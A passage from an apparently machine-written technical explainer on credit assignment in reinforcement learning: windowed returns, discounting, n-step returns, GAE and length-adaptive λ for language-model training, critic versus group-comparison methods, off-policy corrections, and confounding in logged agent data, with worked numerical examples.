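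One test of the method used a simulated emergency department, with patient arrivals modelled on hospital records. The treatment changed the arrival rate by a constant proportion, and patients were less likely to join when the department was busy. Each of the 500 runs covered four weeks in 40,320 one-minute steps. Estimates using windows of 4 or 5 minutes were close to the true effect, while comparing immediate outcomes gave a clearly biased estimate. The share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect rose from 2% with a 2-minute window to 44% at 3 minutes, 93% at 4 and 95% at 5, then fell to 86% at 6 and 79% at 7. Extra noise alone would have widened the intervals without making them miss more often, so the longer windows seem to have added bias as well.

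The stopping rule gave w = 5 here. When Johari and colleagues loosened or tightened its threshold, the median w stayed between 3 and 5, and the typical error stayed between 0.039 and 0.050. Switching the whole department between treatment and control every hour also worked well, but the experimenter has to choose the interval length for that design in advance.

The second test simulated taxis in Manhattan using New York City trip records. Riders saw either a higher or a lower rate per minute and could accept or decline. Each of 100 runs had 500,000 rider arrivals, about 142 hours of simulated time. The platform set the rate for whole intervals of time, so each step was an interval, not a rider. Comparing immediate outcomes gave large errors with intervals of 10, 20 or 30 minutes but worked well with 60. Windowed sums reduced the bias across a wide range of interval lengths but somewhat increased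 the variance, and estimates with w = 2 or 3 came very close to the true effect. With 20-minute intervals, w = 2 covers an hour, which fits the good result for 60-minute intervals.

These successes depend on effects that begin at once and fade. If nothing happens for five steps and the loss comes at the sixth, as with the deleted backup, the estimates for w = 0 and w = 1 differ only by chance. The rule would then probably stop at w = 1, before the window is long enough to include the loss. An experimenter who suspects a delay before the effect should plot the estimate for many window lengths before choosing one.

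### What a window that is too short costs

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, calculate how much an agent can lose by looking only a few steps ahead. Their agent knows exactly what each action leads to. It adds up the next k rewards for every option, counts everything later as zero, and picks the option with the highest sum. For an episode of H steps, they construct environments in which this agent falls short of the best policy by at least

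R_max · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The construction is a series of choices between a good path and a decoy. Both paths pay nothing for k steps, and then the good one pays R_max. The two look identical within the agent's view, and a tie-breaking rule always picks the decoy. In an episode of 100 steps, the agent misses 19 rewards with k = 4, 9 with k = 9 and 6 with k = 15. Doubling the view only about halves the loss, because the environment can always place the reward one step further away.

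An agent trained with windowed returns would have no reason to prefer the decoy, so it would miss about half of these rewards if it chose at random. The result is also a worst case and doesn't show how often real tasks look like this. Wang and colleagues add some evidence from a task in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answers questions by following links through a database of facts. As the required chain of links grew, accuracy fell more slowly with two steps of lookahead than with none. All the strategies performed equally well when forced to take the correct first step, and all failed when forced to take a tempting wrong one. So in this task, a short view hurt accuracy mainly at the first decision.

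Some information disappears altogether if the learner sees only short pieces of recorded episodes. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) construct three small examples:

- An agent chooses left or right, then passes through the same chain of situations either way. Only the end of the chain reveals which choice was right. If the recorded segments start after the choice and stop before the end, they are all identical.
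- A greedy action earns +1 at each step, but using it even once brings a large penalty just after the window. The greedy policy is the best one by the truncated sum and the worse one by the full return.
- The two choices lead to different situations, but the learner's description of them leaves out the difference, and the segments stop before it becomes visible.

In the first and third examples, no amount of data helps. Nidadala and Guthi call a problem "H-sufficient" if segments of length H contain enough information to identify the best policy. They argue that shortening the window is safe only if at least one of three conditions holds: the segments distinguish good policies from bad ones, the truncated sum ranks policies in the same order as the full return, or the data and the learner's description preserve every difference that matters. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee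 safety. In the second example, the segments clearly distinguish greedy from patient behaviour, but a learner that maximises the truncated sum still picks the wrong one.

That learner still fails with a sliding window. For example, if w = 5 and a penalty of 20 comes right after six opportunities to be greedy, the first choice is six steps before the penalty, so its window contains only the gain of 1. From the second choice onwards, the penalty is inside the window, but the first greedy action has already made it unavoidable, so the agent still does better by taking another +1. It gains 6 and loses 20, while a patient agent would have ended with 0.

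The examples with missing information are less of a problem for a designer who keeps complete episodes. The program discards late rewards only when it computes the windowed return, so the designer can recompute it with a longer window. Cutting the recordings into short segments is much harder to undo.

For a conversation, a program can also simulate the later steps instead of waiting for them. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a chatbot's reply by having a second language model play the user and continue the exchange for up to w further turns. The program scores the whole conversation by adding task success to a rating of how well the chatbot engaged with the user, then subtracting a penalty for length. It averages the scores from three simulations. Unlike a windowed return, this score doesn't add up rewards turn by turn, and it has no decay.

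One of their examples shows why a window matters. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without giving details. In one reply, the model writes code at once and makes several wrong assumptions. In the other, it asks which tool the user prefers and how to handle errors. When a judge rated only the immediate reply, it preferred the code. With w = 2 or 3, the question scored much higher, because the window included the user's answer and the correct program.

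Wu and colleagues compared windows of 1, 2 and 3 turns with immediate rewards on a document-editing task. All three windows did better than immediate rewards, and longer windows generally gave better documents with less text for the user to read. They chose w = 2 to balance these gains against the amount of simulation required, since each reply then needs up to six simulated turns. The training conversations for this task averaged only 4.6 turns, so a window of 2 covered much of the remaining conversation. It might be far too short for an agent that works for 50 turns.

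In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with an untrained model. This result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show which window is best, because the study didn't test models trained with other windows.

### Choosing the window and the decay together

Suppose a designer trains an agent to maintain servers, and the logs link each failure to the command that caused it. The designer counts the steps between the two and finds a median delay of 6 and a 95th percentile of 15. Without such links, the designer can randomize whether the agent takes a certain action and compare the rewards at each delay, much as in the A/B tests. Either way, the recordings have to run well beyond the expected delays. If they stop after 20 steps, a failure that takes 30 steps never appears, and the 95th percentile comes out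 too low.

Setting w = 15 leaves one failure in twenty outside the window. If the late failures do the most damage, it makes more sense to choose the window that contains 95% of the damage instead of 95% of the failures.

The decay constant determines how much of this window counts in practice. The table compares three values for w = 15 with independent noise. The last three rows show the number of episodes needed to detect a single effect, relative to a score that uses only the reward at the right delay.

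| | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at delay 6 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Weight at delay 15 | 0.035 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Noise variance | 2.8σ² | 8.3σ² | 16σ² |
| Episodes, effect at delay 0 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| Episodes, effect at delay 6 | 40 | 15 | 16 |
| Episodes, effect at delay 15 | 2,240 | 39 | 16 |

With γ = 0.8, the window is nominally 15 steps long, but a failure at the far end has almost no influence on the score. This setting detects only immediate effects well. Compared with no decay, 0.95 does about as well at the median delay, needs more than twice as many episodes at delay 15, and needs about half as many for immediate effects. On these figures, 0.95 is a reasonable starting value. A designer who wants every delay up to 15 to keep at least half its weight needs a γ of about 0.955.

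The table leaves out correlated noise, the baseline and the way a neural network learns, so the designer still has to try several settings. A small sweep might combine window lengths of 8, 15 and 30 with decay constants of 0.8, 0.95 and 1, and train each combination several times from different random starting points. At γ = 0.8, the windows of 15 and 30 produce nearly the same scores, so any difference between their results shows roughly how much results vary by chance. The program should also rescale the scores to keep updates similar in size across settings.

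The windowed return can't be used to compare settings, because it changes with each setting and a short window leaves out failures that occur after it ends. A fair comparison uses the same undiscounted measure for all settings, such as the total penalty for failures over episodes that last much longer than the longest window. Kernbach and colleagues, for example, train their robots with discounted returns but compare methods by the undiscounted sum of rewards, averaged over 30 episodes.

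The designer should also measure the delays again after training, because the new policy takes different actions and their effects may take longer to appear. If several settings perform equally well, the one with the longest window is best, because fewer failures fall outside it and it requires no extra computation.

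## Replacing the cut-off rewards with a prediction

A longer window reduces truncation error but adds noise. A designer can instead keep the window short and add a prediction of the rewards that come after it. The prediction comes from a critic, a second model that learns to estimate future rewards from the current state.

### The n-step return

Let V(t) be the critic's estimate, at the start of step t, of all discounted rewards from that step onwards. The score for the action at step t becomes

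G(t) = r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + … + γʷ · r(t+w) + γʷ⁺¹ · V(t+w+1)

The terms before the last one make up the windowed return. Textbooks call the whole sum the n-step return, where n = w + 1 is the number of observed rewards. They use the term bootstrapping for building one estimate on another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when n = 1, the score relies on the critic for everything after the first reward. If the window reaches the end of the episode, there are no later rewards to predict.

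In the example of the deleted backup, with γ = 0.8 and w = 5, the deletion's window closed one step before the loss, and the deletion scored +0.64. The rewards from step 8 onward are −10 for the loss and, four steps later, +1 for the second test. Discounted to step 8, they total −10 + 0.8⁴ = −9.59. If the critic predicts this value correctly, the deletion scores 0.64 + 0.8⁶ · (−9.59) = −1.87, which equals its discounted return without a window, so no truncation error remains.

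The critic can also be wrong. Suppose it predicts 0.41 whether or not the backup exists, which is the correct value for an agent that still has the backup. The deletion then scores +0.75, a slightly worse estimate than with no prediction. An error of e in the critic's prediction changes the score by γʷ⁺¹ · e. At γ = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.8 for w = 0, 0.26 for w = 5 and less than 0.01 for w = 20. A longer window therefore makes the score less sensitive to the critic's errors but more sensitive to chance in the observed rewards.

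The critic can learn from complete observed returns or from n-step returns that include its own earlier predictions. The n-step returns are less noisy, but with one-step returns, a late reward is slow to affect the predictions for early states.

### Adding up prediction errors

Instead of choosing one window, a program can average over windows of every length. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, built such an average from one-step prediction errors:

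δ(t) = r(t) + γ · V(t+1) − V(t)

The error is the reward that followed the action plus the critic's new prediction, minus its prediction before the action. A positive error means things went better than predicted. If the critic is accurate, the average error after an action equals that action's advantage.

Adding the next error, discounted by γ, gives

δ(t) + γ · δ(t+1) = r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · V(t+2) − V(t)

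The intermediate prediction V(t+1) cancels out. With the first n errors, all the intermediate predictions cancel in the same way, so the discounted sum of the errors is the n-step return minus the baseline V(t).

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) gives the one-step estimate a weight of 1 − λ, the two-step estimate (1 − λ)λ, the three-step estimate (1 − λ)λ², and so on. The error δ(t+k) appears in every estimate longer than k steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to λᵏ. The average is therefore

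A(t) = Σ (γλ)ᵏ · δ(t+k), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

With λ = 0, only the first error remains, so the score uses one observed reward and relies on the critic for the rest. With λ = 1, all the later predictions cancel and the score is the full discounted return minus V(t), so the critic serves only as a baseline.

The effect of λ depends on the critic, as the deleted backup shows. Let γ = 1, and suppose the agent usually keeps the backup, so the expected return at step 2 is +2, from the two tests. Deleting the backup lowers it to −8. An accurate critic has a prediction error of −10 at step 2 and no error afterwards, because it already predicts the loss. A critic that ignores the backup has its error of −10 at step 8 instead. The two critics lead to these scores:

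| Critic | Action | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | deletes the backup | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Accurate | reads a file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the backup | deletes the backup | 0 | −2.62 | −7.35 | −10 |
| Ignores the backup | reads a file | 0 | −8 | −9.5 | −10 |

With the accurate critic, all the blame goes to the deletion instead of the harmless read. None of the windowed returns did this in this episode. With the other critic, λ acts like a decay constant and has the same weakness, since the read gets more blame than the deletion unless λ is 0 or 1.

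A critic's predictions may not account for something because its input doesn't include it. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses a control problem in which part of the state is hidden. Raising λ removed the resulting harm abruptly. The midpoint of the change came when GAE covered about 1.9 to 3.4 times the period over which the hidden part stays correlated with its past. A λ that is high enough in one environment can therefore be far too low in another.

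GAE also works when the data stop before the episode ends. *Truncated PPO*, described in *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), updates a language model from unfinished answers. According to *rl-triton*, the method uses windows of 8,000 tokens for answers of up to 24,000 tokens.

Near such a cut-off, the usual formula puts most of the weight on the longest available estimate, because it adds the weights of all the longer estimates that the cut-off rules out. With λ = 0.95 and five steps left, the five-step estimate gets a weight of 0.81, compared with 0.04 if there were no cut-off. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) proposes leaving out the weights of the unavailable estimates and rescaling the others to add up to 1, which would give the five-step estimate a weight of 0.18.

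### What λ can change and what it can't

Both λ and γ make the score less noisy, and the formula multiplies them together, so they are easy to confuse. Schulman and colleagues point out that γ below 1 introduces bias even if the critic is perfect, whereas λ below 1 does so only if the critic is wrong. (They treat the undiscounted total as the goal.)

In the earlier variant, deleting the backup earns +1 immediately and the loss comes eleven steps later. With an accurate critic, the deletion's advantage is +0.14 when γ = 0.8 and −9 when γ = 1. These values are the same for every λ, so changing λ cannot compensate for a γ that discounts the loss too heavily.

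In tests on simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99. The best values of λ were lower than those of γ, probably because lowering λ causes much less bias than lowering γ when the critic is reasonably good. But λ = 0 led to too much bias and poor performance.

A four-legged robot learned to walk best with γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.96, which give an effective horizon of about 22 steps, or 0.22 seconds of simulated time. This short horizon was enough because the robot received a reward for its forward speed at every step, and the critic predicted the rewards beyond the horizon.

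### Why the usual λ fails on long texts

A language model that solves mathematics problems typically gets its only reward at the last token. Developers usually set γ to 1, so the final prediction error reaches a token d steps earlier with a weight of λᵈ:

| λ | 100 tokens earlier | 1,000 tokens earlier | 8,192 tokens earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | almost 0 |
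| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| 0.999888 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

At λ = 0.95, a common default from robotics and video games, the outcome has almost no direct effect on the scores of early tokens in a long answer. Those scores depend on changes in the critic's predictions. If the critic learns from targets with the same λ, its predictions for early tokens also depend mostly on other predictions.

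Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied what this does to PPO, the policy-gradient method with a critic, in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*. With standard settings, the model's answers became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell. They attributed this to the decay of the final reward and a poor starting point for the critic.

Developers often start the critic from a reward model, which was trained to score finished answers. It tends to score incomplete text lower, so its predictions rise as an answer grows. This produces positive prediction errors, which add up so that the earliest tokens get the largest advantages. The policy then shifts towards shorter answers. To avoid this, Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic alone, on answers from a fixed policy, until its predictions settled.

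To deal with the decay, the critic and the policy used separate values of λ. The critic learned with λ = 1, so its target at every token was the observed outcome. The policy kept λ = 0.95 to limit noise.

They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, plain PPO reached 5.6% accuracy, GRPO 35.8%, and PPO with both remedies 41.9%. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, GRPO reached 38.9% and PPO with both remedies 48.8%.

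They also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1:

| λ for the policy | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy | 34.3% | 41.3% | 41.9% | 29.4% |

The result at 0.95 can be good even though the final reward still has almost no direct weight at early tokens, because a critic trained on final outcomes can carry the information back indirectly. When the chance of success changes after a token, an accurate critic's prediction changes at the same point.

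Yuan and colleagues argue that separate values of λ add no bias, but they derive this only for the prediction subtracted as a baseline. Predictions that replace later rewards still cause bias if they are wrong.

### Adjusting λ to the length of the answer

A fixed λ treats short and long answers very differently. At 0.99, the first token of a 100-token answer keeps 37% of the final reward's weight, while the first token of a 1,000-token answer keeps 0.004%. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), from the same company, ByteDance, sets λ separately for each answer, so that the effective horizon, 1/(1 − λ), is proportional to the answer's length L:

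1/(1 − λ) = αL, so λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The first token then keeps a weight of about (1 − 1/(αL))ᴸ ≈ e^(−1/α), whatever the answer's length. With α = 0.4, this weight is 0.08, and λ is 0.9975 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and ≈ 0.9997 for one of 8,000.

*VAPO* used α = 0.05, which gives the first token a weight of e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Counting back from the end, the direct weight falls to 37% over the last 5% of the answer, so most of the text still depends on the critic. Even so, removing the length rule lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 60 to 45, so the rule seems to help even when it doesn't bring the final reward directly to the first tokens. Using one λ for both the critic and the policy lowered the score to 33, and skipping the critic's initial training lowered it to 11. Plain PPO scored 5.

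Designers can easily miss the useful range of λ. The value 0.999888 in the table above comes from *Le Critique* (2026), which uses it to keep 40% of the final signal at the first of 8,192 tokens. A search over 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 would miss this range, because the first three values leave almost no direct signal at the first token and 1 applies no decay. *Le Critique* notes that several earlier comparisons of λ = 1 with lower values had this problem.

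In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters practised on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A good training method should reach a score of almost 100% on such a small set. Qi and colleagues used 1,024 answers per round for 1,500 rounds and tested the model on AIME 2025 problems it had not practised on:

| λ for the policy | Progress on the practice problems | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
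|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | fastest | declined clearly after an early peak |
| 1 | slower | no such decline |
| length-adaptive, α = 0.4 | faster than with λ = 1 | less decline than with 0.99 |

Qi and colleagues consider the length-adaptive rule the best compromise. However, they designed the test to make overfitting visible, and they did not repeat the comparison on their larger datasets, where every critic-based method used the rule.

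The critic needed other changes before λ = 0.99 worked at all. Rewards were 0 or 1, but the critic could predict values below 0 or above 1, and training became unstable. Limiting its predictions to between 0 and 1 removed much of the instability.

Training the critic on final outcomes helped further and showed that an earlier measurement had been misleading. The critic had seemed to explain nearly all the variation in targets based on λ = 0.99, even though policy training was still unstable. Those targets were easy to match because they contained the critic's own earlier predictions.

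The program can also apply the decay less often. In the turn-based version of *Turn-PPO*, the critic makes one prediction per turn, so the weight of the final signal depends on the number of turns, not their length.

*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead divides a single answer into segments. A new segment begins at each token the model gave a low probability, since such tokens often mark a new step in the reasoning. The program multiplies by λ only at these boundaries. In a 1,000-token answer with 20 boundaries, λ = 0.95 leaves 36% of the final signal.

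With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 40.98% on four mathematics tests, compared with 38.89% for length-adaptive λ and 38.76% for λ = 1. Length-adaptive λ did slightly better on one of the four tests.

### When a critic is worth having

A critic can show which step changed the chance of success only if its predictions rise and fall with that chance. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by having a model finish the same partial answer many times and counting the successes. When the model wrongly stated in one answer that an equation had a single solution, the measured chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

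Over many answers, a standard PPO critic got the direction right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, which is no better than chance. *TPPO* uses a critic that builds each prediction by adding a learned change to the previous one. With the policy held fixed, this raised the share of correct directions only from 50.7% to 52.7%. Training with this critic still improved two models' average scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points. Better predictions of the overall chance of success may explain part of this gain, because they also make a better baseline.

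GRPO avoids these errors by comparing whole attempts instead of training a critic. Qi and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same total number of answers. The group method used 16 answers per problem, and the critic method used one answer per problem on 16 times as many problems. The critic method did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and one of two 30-billion-parameter models, and the two methods did about equally well with the other. The comparison didn't count the extra computing the critic needed.

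Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, ran more than 1,200 training runs to find out when each approach wins. The answer depends partly on the batch size B, the number of attempts behind each update. A larger batch averages out noise but not the critic's bias. They describe the accuracy of an update's direction by its cosine similarity to the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match:

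expected similarity ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the similarity that an unlimited batch would reach, and ν measures noise. Suppose a critic gives c = 0.6 and ν = 200, while group comparison gives c = 0.9 and ν = 2,000. With 100 attempts, the critic's update is better, with a similarity of 0.35 compared with 0.20 for group comparison. The two are equal at 1,240 attempts, and at 10,000 group comparison is better, with 0.82 compared with 0.59.

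Wei and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (swinging up and balancing a pole) and HalfCheetah (controlling a running robot). Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, with a reward only at the end. The researchers also trained language models on mathematics problems and on command-line tasks of up to 64 turns. The critic-based method was PPO with length-adaptive λ. At the first step, the final reward's weight was about 0.00005 for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5, so the method relies heavily on the critic when α is low.

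In this table, "group from 256" means group comparison led at 256 attempts per update and at every larger batch tested. "Level from 256" means the critic no longer led at 256 or any larger batch tested, and the two methods tied at the largest.

| Task | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | group from 4 | group from 4 | group from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | group from 256 | group from 1,024 | group from 1,024 |
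| Pendulum, 200 actions | group from 65,536 | level from 65,536 | level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | group from 16 | group from 16 | group from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | group from 4,096 | level from 16,384 | critic ahead at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | level from 256 | critic ahead at 65,536 | critic ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | group from 1,024 | level from 1,024 | level from 256 |
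| Command line | not tested | level from 2,048 | level from 2,048 |

Longer episodes mostly favoured the critic. In HalfCheetah, the noise ν of group comparison rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 to 200 actions, so finding the right direction for an update took many more attempts.

In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. With λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, and its predictions don't replace any later rewards. So a critic can be useful without replacing rewards, at least in these tasks.

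On the command-line tasks, the critic-based versions beat group comparison by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update and tied with it at 2,048. The version with α = 0.5 and 128 attempts matched group comparison with 512 attempts, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 attempts, group comparison needed 18% to 29% less computing than the critic-based versions. Wei and colleagues trained each command-line version only once, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. The critics also had access to information hidden from the agent, such as the tests used for grading.

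*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that group comparison can't score an attempt until the whole group has finished. This is a problem when attempts vary in length, because the policy may have changed by then. The paper uses a critic and one attempt per task instead. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) also uses one attempt per task, but without a critic.

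### When the data come from an older policy

When a program reuses stored experience, the rewards in a multi-step sum partly reflect what an older policy did after the action, but the critic should predict what the current policy would achieve. The usual correction divides the current policy's probability of taking each recorded action by the old policy's, and weights each later prediction error by the product of these ratios up to that step. Over many steps, the product can become very large and noisy. Retrace, a widely used method, caps each ratio at 1, which prevents this but can make late errors count for very little.

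Han, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, replace these products with a random stopping rule. The program always includes the first prediction error. At each later step, it continues with probability

1 − min(1, π(a|s)/β(a|s))

where π is the current policy and β is the policy that chose the recorded action. If β gave the action a probability of 0.5 and π gives it 0.1, the sum continues with probability 0.8. If π gives it 0.5 or more, the sum stops. A fixed cap limits the total length.

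The rule uses more of the old data when the policies disagree because it comes from a theoretical version in which two copies of the agent start in the same state, one following each policy, and the sum ends when they first reach the same state again. When the two policies match, the rule uses a single step. Each prediction error uses the current policy's expected value for the next state, so if the critic is correct, the later errors average zero and add only noise. If the chance of continuing were always 0.8, an error k steps later would have an average weight of 0.8ᵏ, the same decay as with λ = 0.8.

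On 11 simulated control tasks, *MINT* reached a normalised score of 0.457 after 500,000 steps, compared with 0.366 for one-step targets and 0.284 for fixed ten-step returns. In a separate test, raising the cap from 5 to 50 lengthened the average sum only from 3.9 to 4.8 steps, and 99.5% of sums stopped before reaching the higher cap. But when the recorded actions came from a much older policy, with a tenth of the current one's training, the average length rose to about 45 steps and more than three quarters of sums reached the cap.

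Other results were mixed. On a set of Atari games, *MINT* raised the mean score relative to human players from 0.465 to 0.512, but the median fell from 0.313 to 0.152. Han and colleagues also measured errors in value estimates on recorded data from simulated mazes. When the policies differed only slightly, *MINT* had lower errors than Retrace on all four datasets, but one-step targets did best in most conditions. They did not test the rule on language models.

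## When the wrong action gets the credit

A windowed return counts the rewards that came after an action, whether or not the action caused them. Sometimes another action caused the reward and the credited action was a bystander, like the harmless file read that got the blame for the deleted backup. Sometimes the cause is luck, such as a server outage that lowers the score of every recent action. Sometimes a confounder, such as a customer's mood, influences both what the agent does and the outcome.

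Luck and actions that didn't affect the outcome slow learning, but they don't mislead an agent that trains on its own current behaviour. A confounder can make a helpful action look harmful in recorded data, and more data of the same kind only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### Why bystanders and luck average out

Suppose the agent in the backup example deletes the backup in half of all episodes, at random, and independently reads the file in half of them. The loss of 10 at step 8 occurs only if the backup is gone. With γ = 0.8 and w = 6, the loss lowers the score of step 2 by 2.62 after a deletion, so the deletion's average score falls by the same amount.

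At step 7, the loss adds −8 to the score whenever the backup is gone, which happens in half of the episodes with a read and half of those without one. The average is −4 either way, so the loss does not systematically discourage reading. But in each episode it adds either −8 or 0, with a standard deviation of 4. With 200 episodes of each kind, the measured difference between reading and not reading would have a standard error of 0.4.

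The same holds for any reward that doesn't depend on the action, for the reason that lets past rewards drop out. In a given state, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero:

Σₐ πθ(a | s) · ∇θ log πθ(a | s) = Σₐ ∇θ πθ(a | s) = ∇θ 1 = 0

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. A later reward that has the same average after every action therefore adds noise to the update but no bias.

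This works even if the bystander and the real cause usually occur together. Suppose the agent reads the file 90% of the time after a deletion and 10% of the time otherwise. The loss now contributes −7.2 on average to the score of a read and only −0.8 to the score of not reading. A simple comparison of averages would blame the read. The update doesn't, because it takes into account how likely each action was in its state. If one weight controls the choice after a deletion, the gradient is 0.1 for reading and −0.9 for not reading. Both choices receive −8, so the average update is

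0.9 · 0.1 · (−8) + 0.1 · (−0.9) · (−8) = 0

With w = 5, the window leaves out the deletion's effect, so the deletion looks harmless no matter how many episodes the program averages over.

A critic can remove the noise from the read's score if its input shows that the backup is gone. But no critic can predict a random server outage that happens after the action, so the noise from the outage remains.

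### How recorded choices mislead

Suppose a company trains a new support agent on the records of an old one. The old agent could escalate a case, which means passing the customer to a manager. Half of the customers were angry. The old agent escalated 80% of the angry cases and 10% of the calm ones. Escalation raised the share of customers who stayed from 30% to 50% among the angry and from 90% to 95% among the calm. For 2,000 customers, the records look like this:

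| Customers | Escalated | Stayed | Not escalated | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 angry | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| 1,000 calm | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| All 2,000 | 900 | 495 (55%) | 1,100 | 870 (79%) |

Escalation helped both groups, but it seems to lower retention by 24 percentage points if the records don't mention anger. Escalated customers left more often because most of them were already angry. A new agent that relied on the bottom row would never escalate, and retention would fall from the old agent's 68% to 60%. Escalating every case would raise it to 72.5%.

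Changing the window or the decay constant γ doesn't fix this. If customers decide whether to stay three steps after the escalation, a γ of 0.8 reduces the apparent harm from 24 points to about 12, and a two-step window leaves it out. No γ between 0 and 1 turns the apparent harm into the true benefit of 12.5 points.

Statisticians distinguish between observing an action and setting it. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses the symbol do(a) for the result of setting an action. Among customers whose cases the old agent chose to escalate, 55% stayed, but if the company escalated every case, 72.5% would stay. Learning a policy requires the second number, but the log directly provides only the first.

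The problem arises whenever the recorded agent knew more than the learner. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) gives the example of data collected by agents with better sensors. Once the learner acts for itself, its own policy replaces the recorded behaviour. If the new support agent can't detect anger, anger can't influence its choices and only adds random variation to the outcomes. If it can detect anger, the update compares actions taken in response to the same mood.

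Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a confounded version of the video game Pong in which a learner watched a skilled program play but couldn't see the opponent or the score. The program hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better than they were. Two standard learners trained on recordings of this play never learned to play well. A third learner, which practised in the partly hidden game without recordings, also failed, so hiding the opponent and score hurt learning by itself, but the recordings made it worse.

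### Repairing the comparison

The most direct fix is to randomise. If the company decides 10% of cases by a coin flip, anger has no influence on those choices, and comparing them gives the true figures of 72.5% and 60%. Measuring the difference with a standard error of 4 points would take about 275 cases of each kind, and so about 5,500 customers in total. The truncated policy gradient estimator of Johari and colleagues relies on the same kind of coin flip. However, randomising means that some angry customers won't get the help they need, and some actions, such as deleting real backups, are too harmful to choose at random.

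If the log records the confounder, no experiment is needed. The program compares escalated cases with other cases, separately for angry and calm customers, finds gains of 20 and 5 points, and averages them to get 12.5.

Recording the probability with which the old agent chose each action is also enough. The program weights each case by 1 divided by the probability of the action taken, so unusual choices count for more. The 400 angry customers who stayed after an escalation count as 400/0.8 = 500, and the 95 calm ones count as 95/0.1 = 950, for a total of 1,450 out of 2,000, or 72.5%. The same calculation for the cases that were not escalated gives 60%. A designer who expects to reuse an agent's logs should therefore save these probabilities, which take up almost no space.

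Sometimes the log contains only a proxy, an imperfect sign of the confounder. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who adjusts a dose to a patient's sensitivity, which the records don't include. In its simulation, a policy that also used a slightly noisy measurement of sensitivity kept its advantage over a standard policy as confounding grew stronger.

A proxy may need to be very accurate, though. Suppose the support log includes a flag that correctly identifies 90% of angry customers and 90% of calm ones. Comparing escalated with non-escalated cases within each group gives an effect of +0.6 points for flagged cases and −14.7 for unflagged ones, or −7 on average. The flag removes less than half of the bias, and escalation still looks harmful. Most calm customers weren't escalated, so the few angry customers without a flag make up almost half of the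 escalated cases in the unflagged group.

Without a good proxy, the program can still calculate limits on retention under each policy. In the log, 495 customers stayed after an escalation. If the company had escalated the other 1,100 cases as well, anywhere from none to all of those customers might have stayed, so retention with universal escalation must lie between 25% and 80%. Without any escalation, it must lie between 43.5% and 88.5%. These ranges overlap, so the log alone isn't enough to determine which policy is better.

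Li, Zhang and Bareinboim use such limits to train an agent. At every step, their method assumes the worst possible reward and the worst next state for every action the recorded player didn't take. It consistently beat standard deep Q-learning on twelve Atari games in which the learner saw less than the recorded player. The rule is cautious rather than accurate, so for the support agent it would compare 25% with 43.5% and wrongly decide never to escalate.

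A designer can narrow the ranges by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden factor could have influenced the results. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the evaluation if the ranges are still wide, unless new data resolve the confounding.

### Comparing attempts from the same state

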